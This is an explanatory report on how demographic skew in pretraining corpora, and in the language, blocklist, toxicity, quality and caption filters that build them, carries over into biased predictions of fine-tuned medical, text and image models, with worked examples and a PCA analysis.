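# How demographic imbalance in self-supervised pretraining data carries over into biased predictions after fine-tuning

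## Pretraining, fine-tuning and the two kinds of demographic skew

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, pretrained an eye-scan model without diagnoses on 904,170 retinal photographs from a London hospital, where the average patient was almost 69. When they fine-tuned it to detect diabetic eye disease, it was less accurate in patients under 40 than a twin model they had pretrained, also without diagnoses, on a younger population in Shanghai.

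Most current systems for text, images and speech are trained in two stages. A developer first trains a neural network on a very large unlabelled collection, the pretraining corpus. A hospital, a firm or another research group then fine-tunes the network for its own task with a much smaller labelled set. Pretraining takes far more computation. Each pretraining run for the eye-scan models took about 16 days on four data-centre processors, while fine-tuning took about 70 minutes per thousand images. Few users have the resources to repeat pretraining, so they take over a finished network along with the effects of a corpus that they did not choose and often cannot inspect. A group of people may be scarce in that corpus, or may appear there mostly in certain roles, and either imbalance might affect the fine-tuned model's predictions.

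### Learning without labels

Self-supervised pretraining takes its training target from the data itself. It produces an encoder, a network that turns a sentence, picture or recording into a list of numbers called features. Many papers call these numbers representations, which can be confused with the representation of demographic groups. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes three broad families of methods.

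One family of self-supervised methods hides part of the input and trains the network to restore it. The language model BERT learned this way from sentences with missing words, and a masked autoencoder does the same with pictures. In the retinal study, it cut each photograph into 196 square patches and hid 147 of them. The encoder turned the 49 visible patches into features, from which a smaller second network, the decoder, redrew the missing patches. Training adjusted the weights of both networks to reduce the error in the redrawn picture. After pretraining, the researchers discarded the decoder and kept the encoder.

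Another family of methods trains the encoder to produce similar features for two copies of the same picture, each cropped, flipped or recoloured differently. *High-Performance Self-Supervised Learning by Joint Training of Flow Matching* (2025) describes contrastive learning as also requiring dissimilar features for copies of different pictures. DINOv2, the other method in the retinal study, does not use such negative pairs. Instead, a "student" network that receives small crops learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network that receives only large ones.

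The last family matches pictures to their captions. Its best-known member is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining), which has one encoder for images and one for text. For an image with features v and a set of candidate captions with features t₁, …, tₙ, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, write the probability that the model assigns to caption k as

pₖ = exp(v·tₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(v·tⱼ / T)

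where v·tₖ measures how well the two sets of features agree and T is a learned number that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Training pulls an image towards its own caption and away from the other captions in the same batch.

Researchers disagree over whether training on images with captions counts as self-supervision. The medical imaging review includes it. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses the term "weak semantic supervision", and *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), a study from Meta, contrasts "language-supervised" models with purely visual ones. Captions supply some supervision because people wrote them, but nobody wrote them as labels for the later task, and they are collected in bulk with the pictures, so they share the collection's skews. This report therefore includes caption-trained models, though their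 results may not extend to purely visual ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO, a purely visual method, on the same dataset with the same architecture. CLIP's features tracked object categories and written text, whereas DINO's responded more to colours and styles. Captions can also state a person's sex or occupation explicitly, unlike a photograph alone.

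### Adapting the encoder

Zhou and colleagues added one new layer on top of the encoder, which uses the encoder's features to compute a probability for each disease category. They trained the model in the two standard ways. Full fine-tuning uses the labelled examples to update both the encoder and the new layer, while a linear probe freezes the encoder and trains only the new layer. For a yes-or-no task, a probe amounts to a weighted sum of the features, w·z + b, where training chooses the weights w and the constant b. A probe can reweight the patient information already in the features, but it cannot make the encoder extract anything new. Because full fine-tuning can change the features themselves, the same pretraining corpus may affect predictions differently under the two procedures.

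Models trained on captioned images can also classify pictures without any labelled data. The user writes candidate labels, such as "a nurse" and "a surgeon", and picks the one whose features are closest to those of the picture. This zero-shot classification tests the pretrained model without fine-tuning, so its results do not directly show how the model will behave once fine-tuned. The same is true of intrinsic measures, which are used to probe a pretrained model's features or word predictions for bias. Downstream measures are used to assess the model's behaviour on its task after adaptation.

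### Under-representation and association bias

A corpus can be skewed in how often a group appears and in what the group appears with. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give each of these a formula. Let s be a list of yes-or-no entries recording which groups an example shows (the groups may overlap), and let π be a list of target shares. The representation bias of a dataset is then

maxₖ | πₖ − E[sₖ] |

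where E[sₖ] is the share of examples that show group k. The formula picks out the group whose share lies furthest from its target, in either direction. Under-representation is the case in which the share falls below the target.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave the choice of that target open because the right one depends on the context. In the London eye corpus, 1.5% of the photographs came from people under 40. That is far below their share of England's population, but it should be close to their share of the hospital's archive, since the researchers sampled the archive at random. Whether young patients count as under-represented depends on whether the target is the population or the archive.

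For association bias, let y be a second list of yes-or-no entries recording labels such as occupations. The bias is

maxₖ,ᵣ | E[yᵣ | sₖ = 1] − E[yᵣ | sₖ = 0] |

For each pair of group k and label r, the difference is the rate at which r occurs inside the group minus the rate at which it occurs outside. The measure is the largest difference over all pairs.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs, 800 of men and 200 of women, and the target is 50% each. The representation bias is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If 10% of the men and 3% of the women appear as engineers, the association is 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07. Using each woman's photograph four times evens out the head count but doesn't change the association. Deleting 58 of the 80 male engineers instead would nearly eliminate the association, but about 79% of the remaining photographs would still be of men.

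| Corpus | Men | Women | Representation bias | Engineers among men | Engineers among women | Association bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 200 | 0.30 | 80 (10%) | 6 (3%) | 0.07 |
| Women's photographs used four times | 800 | 800 | 0 | 80 (10%) | 24 (3%) | 0.07 |
| 58 male engineers deleted | 742 | 200 | 0.29 | 22 (3%) | 6 (3%) | about 0 |

Repetition raises women's share of the engineers in the corpus from 7% to 23%, so an auditor who counted only the pictures of engineers would report progress. The share rises only because the photographs of women are counted more times. The corpus still holds 200 distinct photographs of women, and an encoder can learn no more variety than those contain.

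The association formula subtracts rates instead of dividing them, so it can miss large relative differences in rare labels. If 1% of men and 0.1% of women appear as surgeons, the association is only 0.009, although the label is ten times as common among the men. The group entries record perceived gender, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues infer from the image and the text, and which may differ from how the person identifies.

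Both formulas also apply to models if the model's output probabilities replace the recorded entries. A model has representation bias if, for instance, it gives "man" a higher average probability than "woman" across pictures that contain no evidence of either. It has association bias if it assigns an occupation more readily to pictures of one group. Because the same formulas apply to both, researchers can study how much of a skew passes from the data to the model, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did by training more than 150 models.

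### Lower accuracy, unequal errors and stereotypes

A skewed corpus might harm a group by making the model less accurate for it. For a model that gives each case a score, the usual measure of accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on a decision threshold. When computed separately for each group, it measures how well the model distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones within that group.

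Decisions do need a threshold, and applying one can produce unequal error rates. Sensitivity (the true positive rate) is the share of positive cases that the model calls positive, and the false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it calls positive. Two groups can have the same AUROC and still differ in both. For example, if four healthy patients in one group score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and four sick ones score 0.35, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the model orders 15 of the 16 possible pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.94. A second group with the same scores plus 0.2 has the same AUROC. At a shared threshold of 0.45, however, the model finds three of the four sick patients in the first group and flags none of the healthy ones, while in the second group it finds all four sick patients and wrongly flags two of the four healthy ones.

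Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray classifiers, all of them linear probes on publicly available encoders. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, no classifier showed a statistically significant difference in AUROC between race groups. The false positive rate differed significantly in 107 classifiers at one hospital and in 54 at the other, with medians of 12 and 6 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. The distinction matters because a developer can change error rates by moving the threshold, whereas a poor ranking calls for a better model. In a test of retinopathy detection, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports that the share of missed cases differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged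 60–80, and by 3 points between the sexes. Either a worse ranking or a shift in scores could produce such a gap, and error rates alone can't show which did.

Similar measures apply to text. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) trained a classifier to infer people's occupations from online biographies. It recognised surgeons about 1.3 times as often when the biography used "he" as when it used "she", so an employer who used it to screen candidates might contact fewer women. The paper's other task was detecting toxic comments, where a false positive is a harmless comment flagged as toxic, such as one that mentions gay people.

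Stereotyped associations can do harm even in tasks that have no right answer. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prompted the image generator Imagen for a manager talking to a secretary, the images showed the managers as men and the secretaries as women. No single image of this kind is an error, so a test of accuracy would miss the harm, which lies in the pattern across many images.

### Bias transfer as a comparison

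The term bias transfer has had more than one meaning. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use it for the tendency of a pretrained model's biases to persist after adaptation; their own models learned from labelled images, so their results bear only indirectly on self-supervised pretraining. Steed and colleagues test what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, that stereotypes absorbed in pretraining cause harm in the fine-tuned task. To find out what pretraining contributed, researchers have to separate it from what the fine-tuning data would have produced anyway. A controlled comparison does so. They pretrain one model on corpus A and another on corpus B, keep everything else the same, fine-tune both identically on the same labelled data, and measure the gap between groups in each:

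bias transfer = group gap after pretraining on A − group gap after pretraining on B

Suppose corpus A contains mostly older patients and corpus B a balanced mix. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on A reaches an AUROC of 0.90 for older patients and 0.82 for younger ones, a gap of 0.08. The model pretrained on B reaches 0.88 and 0.86, a gap of 0.02. The bias transfer is the difference between the gaps, 0.06. The subtraction cancels out any advantage of one corpus that raises both groups' scores equally. But the result would also be 0.06 if the model pretrained on B had scored 0.84 and 0.82, in which case the balanced corpus would have made the model worse for older patients without improving it for younger ones. A study should therefore report each group's scores along with the difference. For stereotypes, the same subtraction works with a measure of association in place of the gap.

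The result is relative to corpus B. A value of zero means that swapping the corpora did not change the gap. Both models may still perform poorly for one group, because of the fine-tuning labels or a skew that the two corpora share.

Comparing pretraining corpora that differ only in demographics is hard. Zhou and colleagues matched the number of photographs and the training procedure, but their London and Shanghai corpora differ in cameras and disease rates as well as in age. Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained encoders on a hospital's X-rays and on a race-balanced subset of them, which keeps the hospital the same but leaves fewer images to learn from. Random choices in training also affect bias. *The MultiBERTs (2021)* pretrained BERT models from different random seeds, the numbers that fix these choices, and found that gender bias varied from seed to seed in a test of how models link pronouns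 to occupations. A single pair of models can therefore differ even when the corpora have no effect, so convincing comparisons repeat the pretraining. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly for studying how training produces a behaviour, including by varying its conditions, rather than only analysing finished models.

Because pretraining is expensive, much of the evidence comes from existing models. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, collected 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They measured, among other things, whether a model's features for one social group lie closer to those for pleasant words and pictures than its features for another group do. In a regression, the choice of dataset predicted the strength of these associations, while architecture,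 model size and dataset size were not significant predictors. This is good reason to suspect that the data contribute to the bias, but the models may also differ in ways the regression did not adjust for, such as how long they were trained. The regression also compared datasets by name, without measuring how many people of each group they contain or in what roles. The "downstream performance" in the title is general accuracy on 35 tasks, so a correlation with it does not show that any group fared worse.

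Comparisons between ready-made models have misled researchers before, on a question unrelated to demographics. CLIP models used to beat purely visual ones at answering questions about pictures, and many people credited the captions, but the two kinds of model had usually been trained on different data. When the Meta team trained both on the same collection, the visual models caught up at larger scale. In medicine, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, fine-tuned a chest X-ray encoder and a general-purpose one on younger or older patients only. As the number of positive examples grew, the advantage shifted towards training on younger patients for the X-ray encoder and towards older ones for the general encoder. They write that the difference cannot be attributed to pretraining or architecture alone, because the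 two encoders differ in both.

Bias before and after fine-tuning can be correlated even when little of it transfers. Steed and colleagues found such a correlation in both of their text tasks, 0.43 for the biographies and 0.59 for the toxic comments. They then altered the pretrained model by adding noise to its weights, applying a debiasing method or replacing it with a randomly initialised network. In the biography task, the disparities after fine-tuning barely changed. They attribute the correlation to a common cause, since the pretraining text and the biographies come from the same culture and both associate surgeons with "he".

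## How collection and filtering skew a pretraining corpus

Developers build a pretraining corpus from whatever a web crawler or hospital archive has already gathered, then filter it with software that often discards more than half. A group can become underrepresented at both stages, because the source may include few of its members and the filters may remove their material at a higher rate than other groups'.

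### Who is in the source

Most large text corpora, and many collections of captioned images, come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an active minority of users produces most of the web's content, and that rich, educated, Western democracies are overrepresented in that minority. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports the server locations of 175,000 pages in C4, a cleaned copy of one month's crawl used to pretrain the language model T5. The United States hosted 51.3% of them. India hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines each hosted 0.1% as many or fewer, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many sites rent servers abroad, so the true gap may be smaller.

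For images, the relevant demographics are those of the people pictured. Crawls don't record these, so researchers have to infer them. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), for example, describes software-generated labels for the perceived gender and race of every person detected in 400 million captioned images.

The patients in a medical corpus come from one or a few hospitals, so the corpus reflects those hospitals' mix of ages, as with the London corpus of eye images. Randomly sampling more images from the same archive would not change that mix. Some hospitals also don't record patients' race, which hides any racial skew.

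### Text about a group and text by a group

A pretraining corpus can contain both text about a group and text by its members, and the two amounts can change independently. From text about Muslims, such as a newspaper report on a mosque, a model can learn what people say about them, whoever the author is. It can learn how Muslims write and what they write about from text by Muslims, including an engineer's blog on bridges that never mentions religion. A filter that deletes every page containing the word "lesbian" removes text about lesbians, some of it by hostile outsiders, but keeps a lesbian author's recipes if they don't contain the word.

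Auditors measure text about a group by searching for names and identity words. Text written by members of a group is harder to count because web pages rarely state who wrote them. Some audits rely on what authors write about themselves. Others rely on dialect, which is less reliable because people who speak a dialect at home often write in standard English, and outsiders sometimes imitate the dialect.

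### How small differences compound

Suppose a crawl holds 900,000 pages written by people in group A and 100,000 by people in group B. The pages then go through two filters whose pass rates differ slightly between the groups. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Pass rate, A | Pass rate, B | Pages by A | Pages by B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | – | – | 900,000 | 100,000 | 10.0% |
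| After language filter | 95% | 90% | 855,000 | 90,000 | 9.5% |
| After quality filter | 40% | 34% | 342,000 | 30,600 | 8.2% |

The ratio of B's pages to A's changes at each step by the ratio of the pass rates:

(B/A) after = (B/A) before × (b₁/a₁) × (b₂/a₂)

where a₁ and b₁ are the two groups' pass rates at the first filter, and a₂ and b₂ those at the second among the pages that survived the first. Because only the ratios count, a strict filter can do more damage than a lenient one with the same gap. If the quality filter kept 10% of A's pages and 4% of B's, the gap would still be six points, but B's share would fall to 4.0%.

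Outsiders cannot fill in such a table for most current models. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers increasingly withhold their filtering code and results. Auditors therefore rebuild the filters that older or more open projects have published.

### Language identification

Developers building an English corpus usually start with a program that estimates the probability that each page is in English and drops pages below a cutoff. The cutoff for C4 was 99%.

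In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined whose pages filters remove. They collected 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl that had an "about" page. From that page they extracted the site's topic, its country, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, and the roles individual authors gave themselves, such as "teacher" or "mother". They then ran ten filters, four for language and six for quality, on another page from each site. The audit measures text written by members of a group, but it leaves out race and gender, which few authors state.

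In an audit by Lucy and colleagues, dropping the pages that the language identifier CLD2 scored lowest for English removed East Asian pages 2.4 times as often as Northern European ones. Language identifiers sometimes misclassified English as another language when it contained foreign names or product names. They also gave low scores to pages that mixed English with another language or included a translation. Topic accounts for part of the difference, since 29% of the East Asian sites belonged to a low-scoring cluster about equipment. But after adjustment for topic and page length, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent under all four identifiers tested. The audit covered only pages that had passed a loose test for English, so it excluded any English pages that failed.

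Newer language identifiers have not solved the problem. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers, mostly native speakers, to label web text in 109 language varieties, then tested eight widely used identifiers on it. They measured F1, which combines the share of a language's lines that an identifier finds with the share of its guesses for that language that are right. GlotLID, one of the two best overall, scored 96.5% on clean, professionally translated sentences but 68.6% on the web text, counting only languages it covers. They note that even in English, identifiers do worse on social media and non-standard varieties.

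### Blocklists and toxicity classifiers

C4's developers also deleted every page containing any word from a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that skipped this step and found that the blocklist had removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

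They then sorted the pages by variety of English, using a model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned, against 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned. These figures use dialect as a proxy for which group wrote the text. To study text about groups, they searched for identity words and found that terms for sexual orientation were the most strongly linked with removal. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were harmless, including discussions of same-sex marriage, so most of the sampled removals were of the kind intended. In a broader sample of 100,000 removed pages, however, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters, while others dealt with medicine, science or law.

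Stranisci and Hardmeier tested the same list on single sentences, which removes less text than deleting whole pages. They looked for sentences in Common Crawl that named a person listed in Wikidata. The list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, it removed 3% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. Pornography explains some of the difference, since "pornographic actor" was the most frequently removed occupation among Western women. Most of the overall imbalance existed before the filter was applied, since women made up 21.5% of the mentions before it and, by calculation from these rates, 21.2% after it.

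*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) extended the comparison to four pretraining filters and three guardrail models. Guardrails screen prompts and replies once a chatbot is in use, so they do not change the corpus, but they may suppress the same topics again. The researchers tested all seven systems on Common Crawl sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin. The table gives the percentage that each system flagged.

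| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining filters** | | | | |
| C4 word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase slur list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Guardrails** | | | | |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
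| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

These percentages are high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they do not mean that the C4 list would remove three-quarters of all sentences about transgender people. The result for women is more secure because the earlier study found a difference in the same direction among all mentions of women. The paper concludes that filters in general over-flag marginalised groups, but of the four filters, only the C4 list shows a large difference in these comparisons.

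The figures are most extreme for Central Americans. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about them, and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Rates this high may come from one kind of page, such as an advertisement repeated across many sites, rather than from writing about Central Americans in general.

### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier learns to distinguish a reference collection, such as Wikipedia, from random web pages. The developer then drops the pages it scores as least like the reference. Lucy and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 classifier, whose reference texts were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that a page's score depends heavily on its subject matter, and therefore on its author's occupation. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages removed 33% of those by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate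 agents. Keeping only the top tenth would retain 38% of the pages by news correspondents. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak.

One filter can favour a group that another penalises. At the same cutoff, a classifier trained on Wikipedia alone removed about a fifth of the pages by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama", twice the average rate. But the language identifier fastText placed 29% of the pages by people who called themselves "mummy" in its top tenth. Nearly every filter also scored individuals' pages higher than the more polished pages of organisations, the opposite of what Lucy and colleagues had expected. They tested each filter separately, so their rates cannot show what a full sequence of filters would remove.

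Quality filters can also raise a group's share. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's sample, a classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men but 33.1% of those of Western women. Women's calculated share of all mentions rose from 21.5% to 24.7%. These figures cover text about women prominent enough to have a Wikidata entry, and do not show whether the filter keeps a larger share of pages written by women than of pages written by men.

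### African American Language in open corpora

African American Language is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use. Deas, Vente and colleagues (*Data Caricatures*, 2025) searched for it in twelve open corpora with the same tweet-trained model that Dodge and colleagues used. African American Language made up 0.007% of documents in RedPajama, 0.07% in C4, 0.12% in Dolma and 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, whose compilers had filtered relatively little. In FineWeb-Edu, which the researchers included as a baseline because it keeps only highly educational pages, the share was 0.0009%.

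Deas and colleagues say African American English is under-represented relative to the US population. The blocklist explains little of that shortfall in C4, because the dialect's share was only 0.11% before the list was applied. The rest must come from the source or earlier filters, and from speakers often writing in mainstream English, so a low dialect count doesn't mean that Black authors are equally rare.

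Much of the text the model picked out was not genuine. Three native speakers read 1,054 of the texts it had selected from C4. Even among those the model rated more than 90% likely to be in the variety, they found features of it in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Of the C4 texts that did have such features, the readers thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written, and some came from companies imitating the variety on social media. About 12% of the documents selected from C4 overlapped with hip-hop lyrics, which differ from everyday speech. The blocklist also changed the grammar of the remaining text. Leaving out a form of "to be", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but much less prominent afterward.

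Deas and colleagues then ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 pages classed as African American Language and as White Mainstream English. Thirteen gave lower scores to the African American Language pages. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their reference texts. Dialect may not be the only reason for the lower scores. The researchers chose pages with a dialect probability of at least 80%, but the readers of C4 had found real features of African American Language in less than a third of texts in that range, so some low scores may reflect spam. The mainstream pages were also about 50% longer on average.

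A second test used texts of known origin to avoid this problem. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of real conversations above both tweets and song lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

### Matching images to captions

Collections of captioned images need a different kind of filter, because website owners often write captions for search engines or enter a placeholder such as "blank". Developers therefore use a trained CLIP model to measure how well each caption fits its picture. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited this step in *Who's in and who's out?* for DataComp, a public benchmark for building such datasets. They took 12.8 million image-caption pairs from its raw pool and kept the 30% whose image and text features were most similar.

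Commercial face-analysis software found a single face in about 11,000 of 100,000 sampled images. It labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. Images of men passed the filter 3.8 percentage points more often than images of women, which is a large relative gap when pass rates are between 25% and 29%. Age mattered too, as pictures of older women passed less often than those of older men, while pictures of boys passed less often than those of girls.

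Hong and colleagues sorted the faces into racial groups by comparing their CLIP features with those of photographs of people of known race. The filter passed the Black group's faces at the highest rate and the Asian group's at the lowest, with the White and Latino groups in between. Language made a larger difference than race. OpenAI had trained the filtering model on English captions, and 48% of English captions passed, compared with 30% of all captions. This raised the English share from 35.5% of the sample to about 57% of what the filter kept.

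The CLIP filter passed captions with words such as "gay" or "transgender" less often than those with other identity words, although CLIP is not a toxicity filter. The filter can also add association bias. It passed captions containing "career" or "technology" more often when they mentioned men than when they mentioned women. These differences don't prove that CLIP reacts to the people themselves. Hong and colleagues point out that some groups' pictures may come from websites with better captions, so even an unbiased filter would keep more of them.

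### What filtering gains and what it costs

Developers filter because raw crawls contain a lot of spam, abuse and useless text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that quality classifiers can improve a model's later performance by discarding poor pages, since the pages they keep need not resemble the reference texts. Irrelevant features such as a text's length also affect the classifiers' scores. If the gain comes mainly from removing the worst pages, a lenient cutoff might achieve much of it while discarding less text from groups whose writing scores lower, though the best cutoff also depends on the computing power available.

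Filters can protect the groups whose text they remove. The native speakers who read C4's African American texts found inappropriate and stereotyped material less common after the blocklist was applied than before. Even so, they judged 29% of the remaining texts inappropriate for a model to produce and 25% stereotyped, though they often disagreed about individual texts. Lucy and colleagues note that some authors would also prefer to keep their writing out of training data.

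Current filters both miss toxic text and remove acceptable text. The classifier that removed 45% of sentences in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test kept 69% of the sentences that toxicity filters had flagged. In the 2026 audit, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a pretraining filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these are not the filters' usual error rates.

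These audits all measure the corpus, and a loss of text there does not by itself show harm after fine-tuning. Dodge and colleagues expect models to perform poorly on text from and about the people whose pages the blocklist removed, but they did not test this. They also examined UnifiedQA, a question-answering model fine-tuned from T5, and found that it linked Jewish people with positive answers more often than it did Arab people. C4 has a similar skew, with 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" being positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab", but they caution that this does not establish a causal link. Testing the blocklist's effect would require a controlled comparison between models pretrained on C4 with and without the blocklist applied.

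## What a self-supervised objective learns about a rare group

A self-supervised loss contains no group labels and weights every example equally. The model can still learn a small group poorly, because training minimises the average loss over the corpus and a small group contributes little to that average. How poorly depends mostly on what the group has in common with larger groups, and partly on the training objective.

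### The average loss

Let qₖ be group k's share of the corpus and Lₖ(θ) the average loss on its examples, where θ stands for the encoder's weights. The loss over the whole corpus is

L(θ) = Σₖ qₖ Lₖ(θ)

Each training step moves the weights a little way against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The gradient is a weighted sum too:

∇L(θ) = Σₖ qₖ ∇Lₖ(θ)

Suppose there are two groups, a majority (1) and a minority (2). A step of size η changes the minority's loss by approximately

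−η (q₂ ‖∇L₂‖² + q₁ ∇L₁·∇L₂)

The term with q₂ is the improvement from the minority's own examples, and it shrinks as the group's share falls. The term with q₁ is the effect of the majority's examples. It helps the minority if the two groups' gradients point in broadly the same direction, because a change to the encoder that helps one group then also helps the other.

Suppose the minority makes up 10% of the corpus and each group's gradient has length 1. If the two gradients are identical, a training step with learning rate η lowers the minority's loss by η, as much as if the whole corpus came from the minority. If they are perpendicular, the loss falls by only 0.1η. If they conflict slightly, with a dot product of −0.2, the loss rises by 0.08η, because the majority's contribution (0.9 × −0.2 = −0.18) outweighs the minority's (0.1).

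An encoder that is slow to learn about the minority group can still catch up. As the loss on majority examples nears its minimum, their gradient shrinks, and minority examples contribute a larger share of the total. A large enough encoder, trained for long enough on enough examples, could in principle represent both groups well. For the gap to last, something else must limit learning, such as too little encoder capacity, training that stops too early, or so few minority examples that the encoder memorises them without learning anything general.

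### An illustration with two features

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest example of an encoder with too little capacity to represent all the variation in its data. It is a linear encoder that describes each example by its position along the few directions in which the data vary most. Its reconstruction error equals the variance along the directions it discards.

In an invented example, a majority group varies along direction 1 with variance 4 and along direction 2 with variance 1. A minority group varies only along direction 3, with variance 5. Both groups are centred on zero, and PCA can keep only two directions. It ranks all three by their variance over the whole dataset. Only one group varies along each direction, so this is that group's variance multiplied by its share of the data.

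| Minority share | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.80 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 1 and 2 |
| 10% | 3.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1 and 2 |
| 16.7% | 3.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1, and a tie |
| 20% | 3.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1 and 3 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1 and 3 |

At a 10% share, PCA drops direction 3, although the minority varies more along it than the majority does along any direction. Every member of the minority then gets the same features, (0, 0). If sick and healthy members differ along direction 3, no linear probe can separate them, however many labelled cases it is trained on. PCA keeps the direction once 5q₂ exceeds 1 − q₂, which happens when the minority's share, q₂, passes one sixth. PCA still drops it if the corpus grows with the same shares, or if the minority's share rises but stays below one sixth.

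Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, state the general rule that ordinary PCA keeps the leading directions of the weighted sum of the groups' covariance matrices, Σₖ qₖΣₖ, where qₖ is group k's weight. A group's covariance matrix lists the variance of each measurement and how the measurements vary together. They judge the result by each group's regret, which is its reconstruction error minus the lowest error possible with the same number of directions chosen for that group alone. In the example, two directions could fit either group perfectly on its own, so each group's regret equals its reconstruction error. At a 10% share, the minority's regret is 5 and the majority's is 0.

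This measure comes from *The Price of Fair PCA* (Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues, 2018), which looks for the projection that minimizes the larger of two groups' regrets. The paper proves that the two regrets are equal at the solution. In the invented example, that solution keeps direction 1 and a blend of directions 2 and 3. The minority's error falls from 5 to 5/6, and the majority's rises from 0 to 5/6. A third feature would remove the conflict. More generally, the paper shows that with two groups, one extra dimension is enough for a fast algorithm to match the best fair result.

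They also showed that equal numbers do not guarantee equal error. On a collection of face photographs with 1,764 pixels each, PCA reconstructed women's faces less accurately than men's, with a gap of up to 10% of the total error at 20 dimensions. The gap remained when they sampled men and women with equal probability. Some of it may have been unavoidable if women's photographs varied more. But women's regret, which accounts for any such difference in variation, was also much higher than men's in the full collection.

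Xu and colleagues add a penalty on the largest regret and prove that the solution is ordinary PCA with extra weight on the worst-served groups, provided that the last direction kept and the first one dropped do not tie. (They do tie in the invented example, which is why the solution there is a blend.) Under a further condition, a small penalty reduces the largest regret in proportion to the penalty's size, while the average error rises only with its square, so the first gains in fairness barely raise the average error. However, the method requires group labels, which most pretraining corpora don't record.

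### From PCA to neural networks

The one-sixth threshold has no counterpart in practice, because encoders are non-linear and have hundreds of features, but the ranking of directions may have one. In *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023) analysed a simplified version of Barlow Twins, a method that trains an encoder on pairs of altered copies of an image. They found that it learns one dimension at a time, starting with the strongest patterns in a matrix that compares the copies. They saw similar steps in ordinary deep networks under three training methods, and suggest a non-linear form of PCA as a model of self-supervised learning. *Understanding Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning via RKHS Approximation and Regression* (2023) restates a related proof that the minimum of one contrastive loss consists of the top patterns,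 as many as the encoder has features.

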